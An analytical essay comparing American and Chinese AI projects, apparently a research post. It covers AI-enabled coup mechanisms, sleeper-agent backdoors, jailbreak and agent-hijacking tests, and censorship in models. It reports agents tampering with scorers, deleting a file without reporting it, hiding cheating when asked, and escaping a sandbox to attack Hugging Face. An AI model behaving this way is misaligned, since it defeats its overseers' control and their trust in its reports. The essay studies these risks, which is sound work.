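Rivals within the party once constrained Chinese leaders, but Xi has removed many of them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. After earlier purges, this left only Xi and one other member in good standing on the seven-member commission that commands the armed forces. In Washington, by contrast, a few calls from people outside the government reportedly delayed and weakened an executive order. That shows Trump's circle can still influence him, although in this case it did so to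 reduce oversight.

### Whether the checks would survive AGI

Court orders, subpoenas and election results have no effect unless officials comply with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power without help from most of those officials. The paper focuses mainly on established democracies.

In the first, a leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone. Amodei's argument about soldiers and police applies to civilian offices too. A president who wants to defy a judge needs lawyers to draft the orders, accountants to release the money and managers to carry out the plan. An AI workforce that obeyed the head of each agency would do this work without stalling or alerting reporters.

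Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and want governments to prevent any one official from controlling the systems. A contract for "all lawful uses" is compatible with such refusals, since a coup is unlawful. But someone has to decide what is lawful as events unfold. If the AI defers to the government's lawyers, it will refuse only what they say is unlawful.

China could lose a check on its leaders too. Its army swears loyalty to the party rather than to one person. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, senior party figures used the leadership's own guards to arrest his closest allies, which opened the way for China's economic reforms. AI that obeyed only a leader or the leader's chosen heir would make that kind of correction much harder.

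The second danger is hidden loyalty. A developer could train a model to appear to serve a company or an army while secretly serving the developer, and to pass that loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours that survived standard safety training. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find an objective they had planted in a model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

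Users found a cruder example in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. When asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, the model sometimes searched for what Musk had written about them. Its searches were visible, so users could notice this without an audit.

The appeals court in the Anthropic case also pointed out that a developer influences how its model behaves each time it trains a new version. This was a reason to worry about a supplier with strict ethical limits, but it applies equally to a supplier that wants to please a president or seize power for itself. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Cutting off Anthropic did nothing to establish whom the other developers' models would serve.

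The third is exclusive access to the best AI. A group that had it months before anyone else might use it to plan a takeover, hack rivals' systems or design weapons while courts and legislators relied on older tools. Oversight can contribute to this. Early access under the June executive order lets the government inspect a model for dangers, but it might also let the executive branch use the model before Congress, the courts or the public can.

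Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful systems among several institutions that can watch one another. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in August 2025, when it agreed to supply Claude to the legislature and judiciary as well as the executive. AI could strengthen the existing checks if judges and journalists had systems as good as the president's. Open-weight models from Chinese labs help a little, though they lag behind the best closed ones.

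Nobody has carried out a coup in any of these ways, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes mechanisms without measuring how likely they are. The first mechanism requires AI that can run a government department reliably, which would be hard for today's systems but easy for a true AGI.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Checks could also weaken without anyone plotting. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and soldiers. If AI provided these instead, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens, who could no longer put pressure on it by striking or emigrating. Elections might continue but affect government decisions less. Companies and cultural institutions would also need people less, and governments, companies and cultural institutions could each push the others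 further from serving people.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this with the "resource curse". A state that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people's education and ignore their demands, and a state that lived on AI output could do the same.

The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for natural resources to cause authoritarian rule. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI works like oil, the United States might stay a democracy and China a dictatorship. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, and an AGI could do much of that work.

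The US government currently relies more on taxing its citizens' incomes than China's does. Individual income tax supplied about half of US federal revenue in 2024 but only about 8% of China's tax revenue, which comes mostly from value added tax and taxes on companies. If AI took most jobs, the US government would lose a larger share of its revenue at first, which would give it a stronger reason to care about the job losses. China's government could more easily fund itself from the profits of AI companies, although value added tax still depends partly on what households can afford to buy.

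Chinese citizens have had some influence without elections. The government dropped its Zero-COVID policy in December 2022, soon after protests in many cities and while the economy was under strain. Citizens would find it harder to force such a change if the state did not need them. Americans would still have the vote, which is an advantage as long as officials count the votes honestly and enforce the results.

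### How large the difference is, and how stable

Every well-known index of democracy and political rights rates the United States far above China. In its 2025 report, the research organisation Freedom House gave the United States 84 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and China 9. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which surveys thousands of experts, gave the United States about 0.75 out of 1 for liberal democracy in 2024, and China 0.04.

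V-Dem's 2026 report has since lowered the American score by about a quarter in a single year, to roughly 0.57, and no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy. Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, found an earlier drop on its own 100-point scale, from 67 to 55 between November 2024 and February 2025. On V-Dem's figures, the difference between the two countries is still very large, but it shrank by a quarter in a year, from 0.71 to 0.53, and AGI played no part in that.

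These scores depend on experts' judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little sign of the worldwide decline that experts perceived. Experts who dislike a president may score the country too low. But the courts' treatment of Anthropic is consistent with an intermediate score. One judge found illegal retaliation, another court let a similar penalty stand, and the company could appeal.

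In other countries, democracies have often failed and later recovered. Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) found that only about one in five democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown. Marina Nord and colleagues, looking at all kinds of government, found that about half of the shifts toward autocracy since 1900 eventually reversed, as did nearly three-quarters of those in the last 30 years. AGI would be most dangerous if it arrived between the failure and the recovery, because whoever held power then could use it to prevent the recovery.

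### The power to change course

Voters can remove a bad American government at the next election, while the CCP does not have to face one. China does change its policies, sometimes abruptly, as it did when it ended Zero-COVID and brought Jack Ma back into favour. But the party decides when, and its worst mistakes can last a long time when the leader will not admit them. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. Americans will choose a new president in November 2028, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again.

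How much this helps depends on whether elections stay fair while a government is abusing AI. Suppose voters have a 30% chance of removing such a government at each election. Over three elections the chance of removal is 66%, and it approaches certainty if elections continue. Now suppose the government uses each term to halve its opponents' chances at the next election. The chance of removal over three elections falls to 45%, and it never reaches 50% no matter how many more are held. The first election therefore matters far more than the later ones. Even so, badly damaged elections are much better than none, because without them voters have no chance of removing the government.

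Speed also matters. American elections are held on fixed dates, and if AI began to improve itself quickly, a government could gain a decisive advantage between two of them. Other checks would then have to restrain it until the next vote. In the Anthropic dispute, Lin issued a temporary order about four weeks after the president's announcement and a final ruling after six months. The Pentagon had replaced most of the company's technology before the final ruling.

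## How safely American and Chinese developers build AI

Courts and elections can restrain people who misuse an AI, but they can do little about an AI that has escaped its developers' control. Preventing an escape is mostly up to the developers, and Amodei claims that American developers take more care than Chinese ones. If he is right, the chance that humans keep control (p) is higher for an American project. Even someone who thinks the two governments are equally bad would then have a reason to prefer an American project.

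Nobody can measure p directly, so researchers have measured how much companies publish about safety, how easily users can get a model to help with something dangerous, and how often models break the rules while doing ordinary work. The best American companies do better than the Chinese ones on all three measures, but some other American companies do about as badly as the Chinese ones, or worse.

### What the companies disclose

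Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these labs and gives no comparable count for American labs.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, most of them American or Chinese, on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, an American nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, asked seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, to do the grading using evidence up to 3 June. On its scale a C is worth 2.0 and an F 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), came next. Three companies failed: xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's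 Mistral (0.33).

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Converting the published letter grades into numbers shows that the gap varies greatly by area.

| Area | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
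| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The gap is widest in risk assessment, where the experts could give credit only for tests they knew about. It almost disappears in current harms, which includes how models score on safety benchmarks that outsiders can run. We would expect this pattern if Chinese companies disclosed far less than American ones but their models behaved only a little worse. The evidence is only suggestive, because current harms also covers privacy, safety incidents and military work, and the experts criticised American companies for their military work.

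The institute warns that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company that tests its models thoroughly but does not disclose it gets much the same grade as one that does no tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. But the government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has written one with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. The researchers found that no model had crossed a "red line", the point at which they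 think a developer should suspend work, but they could not rule out that most had crossed an earlier warning line on biology and chemistry. So some Chinese researchers study the same dangers as American ones, but their framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

American developers' safety frameworks have had some effect. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added safeguards to a new model because their own tests could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon. But pausing development would set them back far more than adding safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, those three companies and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and some of them cited their competitors as the reason. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, said that companies now plan to release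 systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the best-known comparison of the two countries' models, which tested three from DeepSeek and four from American developers. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tried to hijack agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions, and in a simulation they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

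CAISI is hardly a neutral judge. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying the results show "American AI dominates". There is also a problem with the test design. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested the models by running their weights itself. It could not have done this for two of the American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, because their developers have never released the weights. If CAISI used the companies' own services for those two, it may have compared a Chinese model without added filters to American products that had them. Another American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, does have published weights, but NIST gives no separate figure for it.

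Other testers have found similar weaknesses, though. In May 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every direct harmful request, but low-skill attacks got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. A jailbreak published for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. That is worse than failing against a new attack, because DeepSeek could have found the problem by trying an already public method.

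Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April in which Kimi K2.5, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The test did not compare how often the models refuse, however, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. NIST reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Ability matters as well as refusals, because a model with poor safeguards may do less harm than a much more capable one whose safeguards occasionally fail.

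### Cheating and escapes

Loss of control depends more on what a model does when an honest user gives it an ordinary job than on what it will do for a malicious user, which is what jailbreak tests measure.

The American start-up Gray Swan tests this by measuring how often agents cheat. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, 20 models each attempt 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

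| Model or group | Developer's country | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | United States | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | United States | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 | United States | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | United States and China | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | United States | 50.9% |
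| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | United States | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot and the American firm Nvidia were among those that cheated most, though two closed American models cheated more. The Chinese models therefore cheated about as much as an American model of the same type, and far more than the best American models.

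Even knowing which company built a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell by 10 percentage points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The margins of error are also wide, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Gray Swan is also preparing new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did badly, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

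Results also depend on the test. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that came top in Gray Swan's table. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. The study included no Chinese models.

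The same two companies have also had failures outside the laboratory. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. This appears to be the incident behind Amodei's warning about swarms. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

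These incidents show that two of the highest-graded companies in the world sometimes failed to contain their existing models. They are weak evidence that American labs are worse at containment than Chinese labs, because an escape becomes public only if the lab or a victim reports it. If Chinese labs had twice as many escapes as American labs, but each was a quarter as likely to become public, the public record would show half as many escapes in China.

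### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off downloaded copies, see who is using them or repair their safeguards. Users can also remove those safeguards, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that models altered this way have almost none.

This makes the difference between 94% and 8% less important for open-weight models. Even if DeepSeek fixed every known jailbreak, somebody could still make a version of its model that refused nothing. The amount of dangerous knowledge the model has matters more.

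Moonshot tried to reduce that knowledge in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot competes on capability, so giving some of it up is better evidence of concern about safety than a speech would be. But the reduction was small, and the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33% on the same test. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November.

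Some American companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Amazon, also publish weights, but they usually keep their most capable models closed. Chinese labs have more often published models near the top of their range, which gives people in other countries cheap AI that they can control, but also gives it to criminals. Developers in the two countries therefore impose different risks on everyone else today. This difference may not last until AGI, since some Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed.

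### Country, rank, compute and published weights

DeepSeek differs from Anthropic in at least four ways that could affect safety: it is Chinese, its models are less advanced, it has less compute, and it publishes its weights. Comparing the two cannot show which of these differences matter, but comparisons with other companies help a little.

Trailing the leaders seems to matter a lot for safety. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the three other companies outside the top three (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77. By this measure, Chinese companies are about as safe as other companies that trail the leaders. Six companies are too few to settle the matter, and the index omits Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model.

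It is also unclear why the leaders score better. Being ahead may bring money and public attention that make a company take safety more seriously, in which case a Chinese company that took the lead might improve. Or the leaders may score better because people who were already worried about advanced AI helped to found Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In that case, taking the lead would not give a Chinese company or xAI a reason to become more careful.

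A shortage of compute could force a lab to spend a larger share of it on safety work. If a full programme of tests takes 2% of a large American lab's computing power, it would take 10% at a Chinese lab with a fifth as much. But xAI failed despite having one of the world's largest data centres, and testing V4-Pro against an old jailbreak would have taken DeepSeek very little compute. Limited compute might explain why Chinese labs run fewer tests, but it does not excuse DeepSeek's failure.

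Nvidia is American and has no shortage of chips, but it publishes its models' weights, so its models help to separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of publishing weights. One of them cheated about as often as the Chinese models and did very badly when testers tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in material it had to read. Faisal puts the success rate of these attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%, while Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November. So an American developer can produce a model with weaknesses much like those CAISI found in DeepSeek's. Nvidia's model is also less capable than the leading ones, so it is hard to say whether its weaknesses have more to do with open weights or with being less capable.

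Nationality most clearly affects what developers disclose, probably because of the law. All five American companies in the index published or updated safety frameworks as deadlines to comply with American and European rules approached. Beijing's rules require companies to register services offered to the public, but have not led DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai to publish a framework. The experts who graded these companies thought they relied too much on official guidance, and described this as "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks. Deferring to the government would make AGI safer only if Beijing imposed the right rules and made them strict.

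### What today's results can predict about AGI

Refusal rates are weak evidence about p because they measure how easily an AI can be misused, not whether it is under control. An AGI that refused every request for help with a weapon could still pursue aims of its own. A jailbreak test would rate it as safer than an AGI that helped anyone with anything but had only the aims its users gave it. Refusal rates do show whether a developer can make a rule hold when users try to get around it. A developer that cannot do this for a rule as simple as "don't help with nerve gas" is unlikely to manage it for subtler ones.

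How a company responds to a known failure is probably a better guide, because a habit of ignoring problems could carry over from one model generation to the next. DeepSeek can be faulted here for failing to fix an old jailbreak, and the American companies for weakening their pledges.

Cheating is closer to what people fear from AGI, but a low rate offers little protection when a company runs many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, on average about ten would cheat, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 10,000. A system that can recognise a test might also behave better during it than afterwards.

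Disclosure lets outsiders look for mistakes the developer missed, though it does not make a model safe. For AGI, it may be worth more than any current score, because nobody yet knows which tests will matter. American companies also have their largest advantage in disclosure. But in existential safety, the area of the index that deals with controlling systems at least as capable as humans, the best grade any company received was a D+.

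The evidence suggests that the chance of keeping control of an AGI is probably somewhat higher today for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind than for DeepSeek or Moonshot. It does not show how much higher, and it is much weaker for an American AGI built by xAI. Even a modest difference could matter to someone with no strong preference between the two governments. For example, a person who valued a Chinese-led outcome 10% more than an American-led one would still prefer an American project if its chance of keeping control were 0.6 and China's were 0.5.

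The difference could also shrink if a Chinese lab caught up, because the leading American companies now make their willingness to pause depend on what competitors do.

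## Whose values the models carry

If developers keep control of an AGI, they or their government can decide what it should value. Tomás B. asked what it would mean to align one with "Democracy" or with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics". Either phrase could describe an AI that follows a fixed text, such as a constitution or Communist Party doctrine, or an AI that defers to whoever has authority to interpret that text.

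An AI that followed a fixed text would preserve the text's mistakes. An AI loyal to the American Constitution as it stood in 1850 would have protected slavery, and one loyal to Chinese Marxism as Mao left it would have opposed the market reforms that made China richer. An AI that deferred to the people who interpret the text could change, but its values would then depend on a few judges or party leaders.

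The two countries' official values differ less than one might expect. The CCP's twelve "core socialist values" include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. Most Americans would accept all four terms, but not the party's right to define them.

In a small experiment in 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic had already written. The experiment showed that a company can consult the public, but Anthropic still decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into rules, and people outside the United States had no vote.

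### How values get into a model

Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which carries the opinions of its writers. A government that controls its press can write a good deal of that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

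To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, extra training on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 articles called China a democracy.

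Developers then adjust the model using feedback from people who compare its answers. Training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer, so it matters who those people are. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback had moved OpenAI's models towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. Developers also write principles down and have a model judge answers against them. Anthropic borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights for its first published list.

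Finally, companies add instructions to each conversation and use filters to block some answers, and they can change both overnight. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. States can influence any of these steps by telling companies which text to leave out, which answers to train for and what to block.

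### What Beijing and Washington require

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also oblige companies to register their public services. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test a company must pass. The company submits 2,000 questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

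A draft of the measures threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the government dropped the fines from the final version, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. Companies still have good reason to comply. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the measures refer violations to other laws, and that the regulator can fine companies or shut them down.

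The closest American equivalent is an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of a dogma to avoid is "diversity, equity and inclusion".

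| | China's measures | The American order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| What models must do | Uphold core socialist values and avoid threatening state power or national unity | Answer truthfully and without ideological bias |
| How the state checks | Assessment and registration before launch | Contract terms and disclosures to the agency |
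| Penalty | Fines under other laws, or suspension of the service | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model |

China's rule reaches much further. An American company that loses a federal contract can still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that fails its assessment cannot offer its model to the Chinese public. But the American order lets each administration judge what counts as neutral, and a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model may apply the government's preferences to the public one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that an administration may punish a supplier by doing more than ending its contract.

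### Measuring the differences

Models' answers to direct questions about politics often change with the wording. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues therefore asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked how favourable the writer seemed toward the person.

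American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Soviet leaders. Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's model favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's.

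Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological idea, so governments can easily abuse rules that demand it. The American order is open to that objection, but its demand for neutrality at least gives critics a standard to hold the government to.

Pan and Xu tested censorship more directly by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between the Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain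 it.

These results compare different models, which vary in many ways besides nationality. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each model the same requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four recent Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

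American models did something similar on a smaller scale, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. The experiment doesn't show why. They may have learned this from Chinese text, or been cautious because political organising in China can put people in danger.

The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without mobilising anyone. Research on Chinese social media has found that human censors also object more to organising than to criticism. An AGI that behaved this way would make it harder for Chinese citizens to act together, which is one of the few ways they can put pressure on their government.

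CAISI, the US testing centre within NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did. Its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the Moonshot model's answers, tested after its November 2025 release, matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI has published no comparable test for US government talking points.

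People in other countries may care more about what a model tells them about their own politics than about what it says about Tiananmen. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon moved on to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China replaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. The models answered questions about food and geography normally, except when the questions were about Taiwan.

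The models differed a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 went wrong about 14% of the time in both languages, whereas GLM-5, from Zhipu (Z.ai), went from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary that might have altered their instructions. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but GLM-5's increase is too large to be noise.

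### Language or country of origin

American models also give different answers in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and had research assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. Across 37 countries where most speakers of the country's main language live, American models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language when the press was less free. The researchers report that these results hold for the newest models.

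For censorship, the country of origin still matters more than the language. Pan and Xu found that switching between Chinese and English changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching between Chinese and American models. CAISI's figures, as reported by TechRepublic, show a similar pattern. DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while American models were at 2–3%. On this test, a Chinese speaker would notice a much larger difference between the two countries' models than an English speaker, who would notice little.

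A test that counted only outright refusals would make the Chinese models look more open in Chinese than they are. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, changing the country in a request from a foreign one to China raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points in English but about 20 in Chinese. The increase was smaller in Chinese partly because the models dodged 23% of political requests in that language, compared with 2% in English, by giving vague answers or pointing to official channels.

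### Whether models value lives equally

An AGI that controlled hospitals or weapons might have to choose whom to save, so it would matter whether it valued some nationalities above others. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested models for such preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, some of which involved saving various numbers of people from different countries. They then assigned each outcome a number for how much the model valued it, with a larger gap between two outcomes meaning that the model chose the higher-valued one more reliably. From these numbers they could calculate how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another.

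OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this, and a patriotic American government would not have chosen it. If these preferences are real, an American company has built a model that undervalues American lives, and a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whom its AI will favour.

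These preferences may not be real. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out that the experiment forced the model to pick one option. When they added an option for indifference, the model mostly chose it. Small, arbitrary leanings can look like firm values when a model has no option to rate two lives as equal. But a real emergency might not offer a neutral option either, so the leanings could still matter in an AI that had to act.

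### How deep the national differences go

Chinese models seem to have much of the information that they leave out of their answers. Liu and colleagues asked four of them to classify political requests instead of helping with them. Three did so without refusing, and 95% of the time they correctly recognised criticism that involved no organising. CEIAS cites a study which found that DeepSeek's internal reasoning often contained sensitive facts that were missing from its final answer.

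Developers can sometimes remove the censorship too. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment by CTGT, an American start-up that trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model said there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models and has an interest in the result because it sells models made in this way, though not from Chinese ones. However, *Guided Intelligence*, by the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. Outright refusals may be easier to remove than a subtle slant, which could explain part of the disagreement.

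In the discussion of Tomás B.'s post, one commenter worried that Chinese models would have no love of freedom because people in China had so little chance to experience it. Another replied that Chinese models often show Western-sounding attitudes because they learn from Western text. Mazeika and colleagues' results partly support the reply. They found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suggested that overlapping training data might be the reason.

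If that continues, an American AGI and a Chinese AGI might start out with similar values and differ mainly in the rules their sponsors imposed. Those rules can change quickly, so today's models are weak evidence of how an AGI would behave, though better evidence of what the sponsors want. Beijing already makes companies train models to protect the party, and it would have a much stronger reason to do so with an AGI.

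### How far the two publics differ

A government's rules for AI are a poor guide to what its people value. The World Values Survey asked people in China and the United States the same questions in its 2017–2022 round. About 93% of Chinese respondents and 28% of Americans said security mattered more than freedom. About 95% of Chinese respondents and 33% of Americans expressed confidence in their government. About 64% of Chinese respondents and 37% of Americans said most people can be trusted.

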